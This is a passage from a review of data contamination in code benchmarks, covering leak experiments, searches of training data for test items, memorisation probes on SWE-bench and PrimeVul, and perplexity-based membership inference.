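Bordt and colleagues measured forgetting before any fine-tuning, but people mostly use models that have been trained further. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, and put five copies of MBPP and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K into the first 2 billion. By the end of the run, the contaminated models' advantage over clean ones was close to zero. Both sets of models were then trained further on the benchmarks' official training problems, which contained no test items, and a gap of 2 to 4 points appeared in almost every case, so the earlier leak could still affect scores.

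The effect of contamination also depended on the kind of further training. Fine-tuning on worked solutions widened the gap only on the leaked benchmarks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also gave the contaminated models an advantage, though a smaller one, on HumanEval, which had not leaked. The error bars leave out variation between training runs, so gaps this small are only suggestive.

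Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, got the opposite result. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on code that included test questions paired with their answers. Without fine-tuning, it did much better than a clean model. When translating Java into C#, it scored 35 out of 100 for similarity to the reference answers, while the clean model scored 21. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on as many as 100,000 examples, the advantage was gone. With only 500 examples, it generally lasted through about the first five epochs. The amount of fine-tuning probably explains much of the disagreement with Kocyigit and Yildirim, since heavy fine-tuning can teach a small model the whole task again.

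Yang, Lin and colleagues also leaked only the questions, only the answers, or both as separate texts. None of these leaks had a significant effect after fine-tuning. This supports the view that seeing a function in pretraining without the label "vulnerable" helps a detector little, although they tested translating, writing and summarising code, not detecting vulnerabilities. A bug report and its gold patch may also appear separately in a model's training data, but a large model might be able to connect them.

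### From the laboratory to large models

A large model trained on a test item once among trillions of tokens differs from the models in these experiments in several ways, some of which would make the effect of leakage larger and others smaller.

| In the experiment | In a large commercial model | Effect on the laboratory estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Many passes over each leaked item | Perhaps one copy or a few | Too high |
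| Leak during fine-tuning, at the end | Leak in pretraining, with much fresh text afterwards | Too high |
| Question and answer together | Often code without a label | Too high |
| Small model | Large model, which learns more from each copy | Too low |
| Exact copies only | Reworded and translated copies as well | Too low |
| Score taken straight after pretraining | Score taken after further training | Too low |

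In the experiment by Evertz and colleagues, the factors in the first three rows probably matter more than model size. A large model trained on the same functions only once, early in pretraining, should therefore gain less than the 0.08 to 0.11 seen with a 20% leak.

The balance is less clear for popular benchmarks. HumanEval's problems are short, come with their answers, and have been copied to many places, so a model could be trained on them repeatedly and late in the run, rather than once among trillions of tokens. Bordt and colleagues found that repetitions spread through the whole run were the hardest to forget. The largest model in these pretraining experiments has 7 billion parameters. Llama 3 405B has almost 60 times as many, so any figure for a model of that size is an extrapolation.

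## Searching training data for test items

The experiments with deliberate leaks show how much a leak can raise a score, but not how many test items are in the training data of existing models. If a developer publishes the training data, researchers can search it for test items and estimate *l*, the leaked share in the weighted-average formula. The estimate depends heavily on what they count as a copy.

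### Matching strings, word runs and word pairs

The simplest search looks for exact copies. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of internet text that can count most strings in seconds. They cut each test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculated the share of pieces that occur in the text. They called an item "dirty" if that share was at least 80%, "suspicious" from 20% to 80%, and "clean" below 20%. Of the 24 benchmarks they checked, 12 had more than trivial contamination. Exact search works less well for code, because renaming one variable changes every piece that contains it.

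An n-gram search looks for runs of *n* consecutive words. A small *n* flags stock phrases, while a large *n* misses edited copies. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a search for shared runs of 13 words in an open collection of 346 million documents. About 0.1% of the documents, or roughly 340,000, shared a run with HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. Most of these documents probably contain common snippets rather than copies of the test, and the paper attributes the overlap to shared sources.

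Jaccard similarity, which Allamanis used to find copied files, allows for small edits. Take these two functions:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result

def add_up(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result
```

Suppose a program keeps only the words and numbers and lists every adjacent pair, such as "def total", "total prices" and "prices result". Each function has 11 distinct pairs. They share nine of the 13 pairs that occur in either function, so their similarity is 9/13, or 0.69. With a threshold of 0.7, the program misses this copy, although only the function's name has changed. In a function with 60 distinct pairs, the same change would leave a similarity of 58/62, or 0.94. The measure can also overstate similarity, because the pairs leave out symbols. A function that subtracted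 each price but was otherwise identical to `total` would have a similarity of 1.

Calculating this for every test item and every training file would take too long. MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing narrows the search first:

1. The program turns each text into a set of word pairs.
2. It applies a hash function, which assigns each word pair a random-looking number that is always the same for that pair. It keeps only the smallest number for each text.
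3. It repeats this with many hash functions, say 250, so that each text has a signature of 250 numbers. For any one hash function, the chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because the smallest number overall is equally likely to come from any of the word pairs, and the two texts agree only if it comes from a shared one.
4. It cuts each signature into bands, say 25 bands of 10 numbers. Two texts become candidates if at least one whole band is identical.
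5. It calculates the actual Jaccard similarity of the candidates and flags those above the threshold.

With these settings, two texts with similarity *s* become candidates with probability

$$1-(1-s^{10})^{25}$$

The program picks out a pair of texts with a probability of over 99.9% if their similarity is 0.9 and about 2% if it is 0.5, so it can skip most unrelated texts. At the threshold of 0.7, the probability is only 51%, so the program would miss about half of those pairs.

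### 83 benchmarks and one model's training data

*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) used this method to look for 83 software engineering benchmarks in the training data of StarCoder, an open code model from 2023. It searched 46 million files in Python, Java and C/C++ for about 109,000 test items, using word pairs and a threshold of 0.7. With each item matched only to files in its own language, there were 1.7 trillion possible comparisons.

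The program flagged about 6,700 pairs, which eight experienced programmers checked by hand. Two of them judged each pair independently, and a third settled any disagreement. They counted a pair as a duplicate if the two pieces of code were identical apart from formatting and comments, or if they did the same thing but used different names, for example.

About 72% of the pairs the program flagged were not duplicates. Most of these false alarms came from SWE-bench and two Java code-review datasets. In one of the code-review datasets, none of the 1,330 flagged pairs were duplicates. Across the other 80 benchmarks, about 63% of flagged pairs were real duplicates. Automatic counts are therefore much more reliable for some benchmarks than for others, and only checking by hand shows which counts are wrong.

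| Benchmark | Task | Items with a duplicate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | repairing small programs | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | clone detection | 508 of 912 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy | repairing Python projects | 55 of 501 | 11.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | issue fixing | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| HumanEval | code generation | 3 of 164 | 1.8% |
| MBPP | code generation | 4 of 974 | 0.4% |
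| Devign | vulnerability detection | 7 of about 2,730 | 0.3% |

The average leaked share was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. These averages weight every benchmark equally. QuixBugs has only 40 tasks but contributes 2.8 of Python's 4.8 percentage points, and the other 35 Python benchmarks average 2.0%. Java's average falls to 0.7% without BigCloneBench. Across all Python benchmarks, 606 of about 46,000 items leaked, or 1.3%.

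Zhou and colleagues also conclude that program repair has a serious leakage problem, because average leakage across its nine benchmarks is 12.5%. Without QuixBugs the average is 1.5%, so the evidence supports a warning about particular repair benchmarks but not about program repair in general.

A few sources account for much of the leakage. StarCoder's training data contained a copy of the whole QuixBugs repository, and 504 of the 508 leaked BigCloneBench items came from a single repository, "elasticsearch". Three repositories supplied over 40% of all confirmed duplicate pairs. Many other duplicates came from repositories of people's solutions to LeetCode programming exercises. Zhou and colleagues attribute the SWE-bench overlap to GitHub issues in the training data.

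The leaked share is also a poor measure of how useful the leaked material is. QuixBugs consists of faulty programs and their repairs, so a copy of the repository can include the answers. A copy of one BigCloneBench method doesn't normally reveal how the benchmark labels its pairs, so the 55.7% figure probably overstates the effect of leakage on clone-detection scores.

### The gap on APPS

Zhou and colleagues tested whether leaked problems raise scores by running StarCoder on APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from programming websites. The 7-billion-parameter version had a pass@1 of 4.4% on leaked test problems and 0.9% on the others, which they report as a 4.9-fold difference.

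They also report that 10.8% of APPS leaked, but they list 108 leaked problems out of 10,000, which is 1.1%. The 10.8% figure would be right for a benchmark of 1,000 problems, so it is probably an arithmetic error. Correcting it lowers the Python average from 4.8% to 4.5%.

The 4.9-fold difference comes from very few solved problems. The published percentages fit a test set with 45 leaked problems, of which the model solved six, each in one of three attempts. They would also fit 12 solved problems out of 90. Solving six of 45 gives a pass@3 of 13.3% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 27%), compared with 2.2% on the other problems. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the true ratio could be from about two to twelve.

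Even a large ratio can have almost no effect on the overall score. If 45 of the 5,000 test problems leaked, *l* is 0.9%, and multiplying it by the 3.5-point gap gives an inflation of 0.03 points. The leak would have raised StarCoder's pass@1 on APPS from about 0.90% to 0.93%.

### Searching inside files

Comparing whole texts is a poor way to find a short function in a long file. If a file with 500 distinct word pairs contains an exact copy of `total`, with its 11 pairs, the Jaccard similarity is only 11/500, or 0.02. The search by Zhou and colleagues probably missed many such copies, so their figures are best read as minimums.

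Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched within files of training code for benchmark reference solutions. They slid a window through the code one character at a time and scored each stretch by how many characters would have to change to turn it into the solution. For each solution, they kept the 500 closest programs and used Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares program structure and ignores identifier names, to compare them with the solution again. They counted a solution as present if either comparison gave a perfect score.

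They applied this to the GitHub part of the Pile, an open collection of text and code, and to the Python part of The Stack, the source of StarCoder's training data. They found 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions in the Pile and 18.9% in The Stack. For MBPP, they found 3.6% and 20.8%.

These shares are far above the 1.8% and 0.4% that Zhou and colleagues found, partly because a sliding window can find short functions. But the structural comparison also matches pairs that a person would reject. For example, it rated a function that counts values of zero or below as a perfect match for an MBPP solution that counts the positive numbers in a list. Riddell and colleagues acknowledge such false positives. The true share of copied solutions in The Stack probably lies between the two estimates.

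They then ranked the problems by their similarity to the training code and compared models' accuracy on the top and bottom tenths.

| Model | Training data | MBPP, most similar | MBPP, least similar | HumanEval, most similar | HumanEval, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | The Stack | 72% | 22% | 75% | 31% |
| Pythia 12B | the Pile | 40% | 8% | 56% | 0% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B | the Pile | 48% | 6% | 63% | 0% |

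The gaps range from 32 to 62.5 points, which is too large to be chance even though a tenth of HumanEval is only about 16 problems. Ganhotra (2026) cites them in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* to argue that scores on old public benchmarks "start to measure exposure as much as capability". But the gaps alone do not show that exposure caused them.

Removing the problems with a perfect match lowered StarCoderBase's MBPP score from 41.6% to 33.8% but did not change the order of the three models. This is weak evidence that contamination does not affect rankings, because StarCoderBase started more than 20 points ahead of the other two. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) reports that the ranking of models changed between contaminated and uncontaminated datasets.

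### Are leaked problems just easier?

These gaps could also reflect difficulty, since easier tasks may spread more widely. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the easier problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems, were more likely to have a duplicate in Olmo 3's training data.

Riddell and colleagues tested whether models do better on problems that appear in their training data because those problems are easier. Of MBPP's 500 test problems, 104 had a perfect match in The Stack, and only two of these also had one in the Pile. StarCoderBase, trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 problems and 33.8% of the rest. If the 104 were easier, CodeGen-NL 16B, trained on the Pile, should also do better on them, but it solved 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of all 500.

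This is good evidence that something in The Stack helped StarCoderBase with these problems, but it doesn't show whether the model memorised solutions or learned common Python patterns, since many of the matches may be structural. CodeGen-NL is also much weaker at programming, so a problem could be easy for StarCoderBase but too hard for CodeGen-NL. A model of similar strength trained on other data would be a better control.

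The same test does not work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems with a perfect match in the Pile also have one in The Stack. Zhou and colleagues did not test for difficulty on APPS, although they could have compared problems within each of its three difficulty levels. The three StarCoder models they tested, with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, seem to have solved five, five and six leaked problems respectively. Memorisation usually increases with model size, so the problems being easy would explain these similar results at least as well as leakage would, but the numbers are too small to tell which explanation is right.

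### Why estimates for MBPP range from 0.4% to 100%

Newer audits find much more overlap because they count more kinds of similarity. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each test item, they took the closest training texts and had a language model judge whether each one posed the same task, posed a more general one, or supplied the key idea for solving the test item.

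| Search | Training data | What counts as a match | Share of MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | StarCoder's Python files | whole texts that people judged to be duplicates | 0.4% |
| Riddell and colleagues | the Pile, GitHub part | a solution with the same text or structure | 3.6% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Stack, Python part | a solution with the same text or structure | 20.8% |
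| Spiesberger and colleagues | Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of its pretraining data | the same task, a more general one, or the key idea | 100% |

*MHPP* (2024) reports a 65.4% overlap for MBPP, measured with a different leakage-detection tool. It suggests that the overlap may exist because the crowd workers who wrote MBPP's problems could consult the internet.

The 100% figure reflects the simplicity of MBPP's problems as much as it reflects leakage. One problem asks for the volume of a sphere, and the matching training text is a one-line C function that calculates it. Another asks for a function that removes odd numbers from a list. Any large collection of code will contain such functions, and a model that learns from them learns some ordinary programming.

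For CodeForces, whose problems are much harder, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one duplicate for 76% of problems. In 63% of the duplicate pairs, the two problems had different descriptions but the same algorithm. Such pairs matter for a benchmark presented as a test of whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems, although a teacher would hardly call it cheating if students practiced on one problem and got the other in an exam.

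A search this broad is also sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of unrelated pairs, it would find at least one false "duplicate" among 100 candidates for over 99% of problems. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs. For MBPP, the first judge accepted about 40% of the candidates, far too many for such errors to explain. The CodeForces figure is less certain, because real duplicates are much rarer there.

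### Repositories that already contain the fix

Bug-fixing benchmarks can leak into training data even if nobody copies a task. When a project accepts a fix, the repaired lines become part of its code and usually stay there, so anyone who later downloads the project as training data also gets the gold patch.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2, which succeeded The Stack and stores recent snapshots of repositories. They found that the dataset contains over 85% of the source repositories of six bug-fixing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. For more than half of the tasks, the project still contained the repaired code.

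This is consistent with the 10.6% that Zhou and colleagues found for SWE-bench Verified, because they looked for near-copies of benchmark items, whereas Wu and colleagues looked for repaired code. A snapshot does not mark which lines came from a fix or link them to the bug report, and answers without their questions had little effect in the experiments with small models.

SWE-bench Pro is a newer and harder benchmark of the same kind, and its builders chose projects partly for licences that discourage companies from training on the code. *AgentSeal*, a forum post about an auditing tool, describes the only search of training data for the benchmark's tasks so far. It reports that 12 of the 731 public tasks overlap with the tool's index of code, and that copies of 234 gold patches exist outside their original repositories. The copies have no dates, so people may have made them after the benchmark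 came out. The post identifies places to look for contamination but does not estimate how much there is. Separately, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

### Filtering training data

Most filters that developers have disclosed for removing test items look for exact copies or shared runs of 10 to 20 words. A filter removed text matching HumanEval and MBPP from The Stack, but Riddell and colleagues still found traces of both benchmarks there.

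Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicate pairs they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, while all the filters together removed 10.9% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. But a filter that removed every equivalent of an MBPP problem would also delete a lot of basic programming material.

Filters can also miss the test items they are designed to catch. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score and have since corrected the error.

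For bug-fixing tasks, a developer can filter training data by task identifier or by repository. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes both checks for three fine-tuning datasets. No identifiers matched those in SWE-bench Verified, but this is weak evidence against leakage because each dataset names its tasks differently, so the same bug would have a different identifier. The repository check, which is more informative, found only one of the benchmark's 12 repositories, Flask. Two of the datasets contained one Flask task each, and neither was the benchmark's own Flask task.

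Excluding a repository is a cautious choice for fine-tuning, where a developer can easily find tasks elsewhere. It would do more harm in pretraining, because a model trained without any Django code would be less useful to the many programmers who work with Django. Zhou and colleagues recommend excluding repositories with names that contain a benchmark's name or words such as "leetcode". Filtering by benchmark name would have kept out the QuixBugs copy while losing almost no useful code, but filtering by words such as "leetcode" would also discard plenty of legitimate code.

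### What these searches can't find

A text search finds only material whose wording resembles the test item. For the Django login fix, a release note might explain in plain English that the check should stop early if the username or password is missing. The note would give away the solution but share almost no word pairs with the patch. Forum discussions, tutorials and translations into other programming languages cause the same problem, and training on reworded test items can raise scores considerably. An embedding search can find some of this material, but it also returns more doubtful matches.

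The larger obstacle is that the companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data. Zhou and colleagues suggest searching the largest open collection instead. A match shows that the material was public, so a company could easily have collected it. It doesn't show whether the company kept it, how many copies the model trained on, or whether the model memorised it. Finding no match is even less informative, because a company may also train on licensed, private or machine-written text that no open collection contains. Researchers therefore have to look for signs of leakage in these models' behaviour, although the perplexity test that Zhou and colleagues tried on StarCoder worked poorly.

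## Testing what models remember of benchmark tasks

Researchers who can't search a model's training data can still test the model itself. The results bear on three claims: that a test item was in the training data, that the model can reproduce it, and that this raised the model's score. None of these claims implies the next. A model can forget an item it was trained on, as Bordt and colleagues found, or reproduce a fix that it could have produced without having seen it. It can also gain from material that it can't reproduce word for word, as CodeLlama did from reworded copies of HumanEval.

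### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

SWE-bench normally gives a model the whole repository to search. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the project's name and the text of the issue, and asked for the path of one file that needed changing. An answer was right if the gold patch changed that file. The repositories have about 760 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost always fail.

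For comparison, they asked the same question about other issues. The last column excludes issues that mention a file path or an import statement, because these could reveal the answer.

| Issues | Number | o3 | Average of ten models | Average without path hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 200 | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 39% |
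| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 50% | 37% |

The averages come from the paper's chart, which differs by a few points from the ranges in its text. Liang and colleagues also report drops of up to 47 points on C# projects, but that comparison changes the programming language as well as the projects.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked models to name every file that the fix changed. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, on 500 issues from five other projects in the BeetleBox collection, and on two batches from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new issues. In a second version of the test, they also gave the models the repository's file names. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

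| Test set | All files, issue only | At least one file, issue only | All files, with list | At least one file, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 21% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise that the models found all the files in a fix almost six times as often on Verified as on BeetleBox. Much of that difference may come from the number of files in each fix, which the paper doesn't report. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct file, it named all of them 89% of the time on Verified and 28% on BeetleBox, which suggests that BeetleBox's fixes usually involve more files. The model named at least one correct file 1.7 times as often on Verified, still a large difference.

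The file list helps to explain that difference. When given the list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one correct file slightly more often on the January batch of SWE-rebench than on Verified, so it could interpret the newer issues well enough to choose a file. Without the list, it lacked the file names for those issues, but it seemed to have already memorized the names for Verified.

### Memory of the fix or knowledge of Django?

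A model might name the right file because it knows the project, even if it has never seen the fix. An experienced Django developer who reads that a login check shouldn't query the database without a username could probably name `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, and a model trained on Django's code might do the same. The comparison by Prathifkumar and colleagues can't rule this out, because BeetleBox and SWE-rebench also use different projects.

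The newer issues in Liang and colleagues' experiment are a better test, since they come from the same projects as SWE-bench. If general knowledge of those projects explained the results, the models should have done almost as well on the newer issues as on SWE-bench. Instead, they did 17 points worse on average, and no better than on projects outside SWE-bench. This also counts against the paper's second conclusion, that models have a general bias towards SWE-bench's twelve repositories.

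Models may score lower on newer issues for reasons other than memorization. Newer issues may concern files that didn't exist when the models were trained, and they may come from a different mix of projects. Django supplies 46% of Verified, so if its files are easy to guess, models would score lower on a sample with less Django. Comparing old and new issues within each project, using only issues fixed in a single file, would remove most of this doubt.

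The models had probably seen many of the older issues alongside their fixes, but not necessarily as part of the benchmark. Their average was only 3 points higher on Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench. Liang and colleagues see that gap as a sign that models memorised the curated tasks in particular, but it could also arise because the developers who screened Verified removed vague issues, and the file is easier to guess from a clear issue.

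Naming a file also does not prove that a model's score is too high. In the real test, the model can search the repository, so remembering a path may save it only a few steps. If the model simply knows Django well, its score fairly measures its ability on Django but overstates its ability on other projects, which is a problem of data imbalance rather than leakage.

### Reciting code

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce code. They removed every function that the gold patch changed, gave the model the issue and the rest of the file, and asked it to write the missing functions. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in its answer that also occurred in the repaired code.

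Claude Opus 4 had the highest overlap, 35% on Verified. It had 18% on newer issues from the same projects and 14% on other Python projects. Most of the other models had much less overlap, so the often-quoted 35% does not describe language models in general. GPT-4.1 had 8% on Verified and 6% on the newer issues, and its highest overlap, 12%, was on the C# tasks.

Even for Opus 4, the overlap may come from the old version of the code. If a fix changes three lines of a 40-line function, a model that has memorised only the faulty version can still match most of the repaired one. Such overlap would show that the model was trained on the project's code, but not that it had memorised the fix.

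In a third test, Liang and colleagues showed the models the lines just before each change in the gold patch and asked them to continue. Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 32% of the tasks, and the other seven models did so in 12% to 21%. Some of these blocks may be short enough to guess, and a patch with many blocks gives a model more chances to match one. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified and not on newer code, which could have shown how often models match a block by guessing.

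### OpenAI's questioning of three models

In its audit of February 2026, OpenAI used one model to question others. GPT-5 tried to get benchmark material out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, the procedure was as follows:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, the gold patch and the tests.
2. It questioned the target model over 15 turns. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the target's answer, and could adapt its approach to earlier replies.
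3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the reply contained, from "none" to "strong".
4. For replies rated "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Staff then reviewed by hand the examples that OpenAI published.

OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem for some tasks. It published one example for each model, and some are stronger evidence than others.

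In the most convincing example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task identifier, which contains the project's name and a number. It described a bug in how Django checks usernames, then produced the gold patch, including the right line numbers. The patch changes the ending of two regular expressions so that they no longer accept a trailing line break. General knowledge of Django would hardly let a model connect that number with that fix.

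In GPT-5.2's example, the Django login fix, the question included the identifier and part of the issue's title, which said that the function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and produced both added lines, but put them in the wrong place, before the code that looks for the username under another name. There, they could block logins on sites that use an email address as the username. OpenAI nevertheless calls this the exact gold patch. The answer shows knowledge of Django's login code, but GPT-5.2 could have worked out the fix from the hint in the title.

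Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The gold patch deletes those lines, which were already in the repository that a model receives during the test. Quoting them therefore shows that Opus 4.5 had memorised part of Astropy, but not that it had seen the fix. The question had also explained what the change was meant to do.

The audit is good evidence that some test material was in the training data of at least one model. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks on which each model gave a "strong" reply, so readers can't use the audit to estimate the leaked share *l*. They also can't use it to rank the three models, because the models' abilities probably differ considerably, as OpenAI acknowledges.

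OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro and found far fewer signs of contamination. No model produced a complete gold patch. This suggests that persistent questioning doesn't extract patches from every public benchmark, but Pro's tasks are also harder, so their fixes may be harder to reproduce from memory. OpenAI then recommended Pro as a replacement, though it later found many faulty tasks there too.

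A developer could use such a screen to remove suspicious tasks and report the score on the rest. The difference between that score and the score on all tasks wouldn't measure only inflation, because short, well-known fixes are easier both to recite from memory and to work out.

### When tests require more than the issue describes

Remembering a benchmark task helps a model most when the tests can reject a correct fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a way to find such tasks in benchmarks like SWE-bench. A reviewer lists everything the tests require, including names, values and error messages, and marks each requirement as settled by the task description, settled by convention or existing code, or open. If the reviewer can describe a reasonable correct fix that would fail the tests, the task gets one of the two worst ratings, even if most developers would have made the choice the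 tests require.

In one of its examples, an issue reports that saving a user crashes if the name contains an emoji. The test calls an internal function directly and checks that it replaces the emoji with a question mark. A programmer who made the software store the emoji correctly would fix the crash but fail the test. To pass, a model has to make the same arbitrary choice as the original developer, by luck or because it has seen that choice.

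OpenAI looked for such problems in 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. One task asks for a tool in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, to display type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name fails.
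- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and covered behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One SymPy fix had resolved three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.
- The other seven tasks had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. The 82 tasks make up 16% of Verified's 500, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI didn't review. If none of the 82 could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

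Suppose that a model with no memory of the fixes passes 10% of the 82 flawed tasks by luck, while a model that remembers the fixes passes all of them. Memory would then add almost 15 points to the score on the whole benchmark. On well-specified tasks that a model already solves 90% of the time, memory can raise the pass rate by at most 10 points.

This may have happened with GPT-5.2. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, which contributed 6.2 points to its score. In one task, the tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a parameter of that name "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django 4.1 did introduce it, so a developer working on the issue before that release couldn't have looked this up.

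This example comes closest to connecting exposure with a higher score, because GPT-5.2 used information from after the fix to meet a requirement missing from the issue. The information may have come from Django's release notes rather than a copy of the benchmark, but it gave the same advantage. The 6.2 points are an upper limit on what memory added through these tasks, since GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing. For example, it could have guessed the name `get_annotation`, because the same Pylint file already contains a function called `get_visibility`.

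To measure the effect properly, OpenAI would need a comparable model that had never seen the fixes, or it could rename the required functions in the gold patches and tests and run GPT-5.2 again. If the model relied on memory, it would keep using the old names and fail. If it guessed names from convention, it would fail about as often as before, provided the new names were equally natural.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of both flawed tests and contamination, and asked other developers to stop too. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

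### Models that couldn't recite PrimeVul

Evertz and colleagues looked for the same kind of memory in vulnerability detection and found none. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, on material from PrimeVul. For each of 100 commits, they gave the models the project's name, the commit's identifier and the first half of the commit message, and asked for the whole message. They then did the same with 100 functions.

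None of the models reproduced a single message or function, even when Evertz and colleagues accepted any answer with a word-level Jaccard similarity of at least 75%. Chat models may be able to recite text but have learned from later training not to, so the team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 complete commit messages to encourage recitation. It still reproduced none of the original messages.

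They consider this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely. It is strong evidence that these models can't readily recite PrimeVul, but much weaker evidence that PrimeVul's code was missing from their training data, because long texts are hard to recite, as Schaeffer and colleagues found. Evertz and colleagues also found no trace of PrimeVul's repositories in the web snapshots that GPT-3's developers listed as a source. But the models they tested are newer than GPT-3, and developers can collect code directly from GitHub.

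A sample of 100 can also miss rare cases. A model that recites no items in 100 attempts could still be able to recite as many as 3% of them (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). This makes the result easier to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. If a model could recite 1% of items, a search through all 500 tasks in Verified could find five examples, while more than a third of random samples of 100 would contain none. OpenAI also used newer models and allowed 15 turns of questioning for each task.

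*DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking chip designs, reports a similar result. It hid two passages in each of 60 task descriptions and gave models one attempt to restore the exact wording of each passage. The models rarely succeeded. Experts had written these descriptions for the benchmark, so the result is a useful baseline for how often models restore such text by guessing. It doesn't rule out that the models had seen the underlying chip designs.

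### Judging membership from probabilities

A model may show subtler signs of having seen an item that it can't recite. Membership inference looks for these signs, most often by measuring how predictable the text is to the model. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *T* tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. If every token gets 90%, it is 1.11. Training on a text usually lowers its perplexity, but so does training on similar texts. A standard loop over a list has low perplexity in any good code model, whether or not the model has seen that particular loop.

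Zhou and colleagues tested whether low perplexity identifies leaked benchmark items. They used 1,300 items, half leaked and half clean according to their search of StarCoder's training data. When they ranked the items by perplexity, usually between 40% and 50% of those with the lowest values had leaked, so choosing items at random would have worked at least as well. Among items with a perplexity above 10, leaked ones outnumbered clean ones. This may be because the leaked and clean items came from different benchmarks, some of which contain less predictable text than others.

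#### Comparing an item with its own variants

*SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by comparing each item only with ten rewritten variants of itself. A language model renames functions and variables and replaces the test examples, but keeps what the code does. The method flags the item as leaked if the original has a lower perplexity than all ten variants. In one case, the original had a perplexity of 1.71 and the variants ranged from 2.03 to 2.76.

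To measure the method's accuracy, they trained two models further on half of a set of APPS problems, mixed with general text, and then tried to use the method to tell the two halves apart. They also tried a version for models whose probabilities aren't available. It gives the model the beginning of each text and measures how closely its continuation matches the rest. The table shows the error rates. Random guessing would give 50%.

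| Information used | Passes through the data | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 25% | 30% |
| Token probabilities | 5 | 9% | 16% |
| Written output only | 1 | 45% | 48% |
| Written output only | 5 | 18% | 21% |

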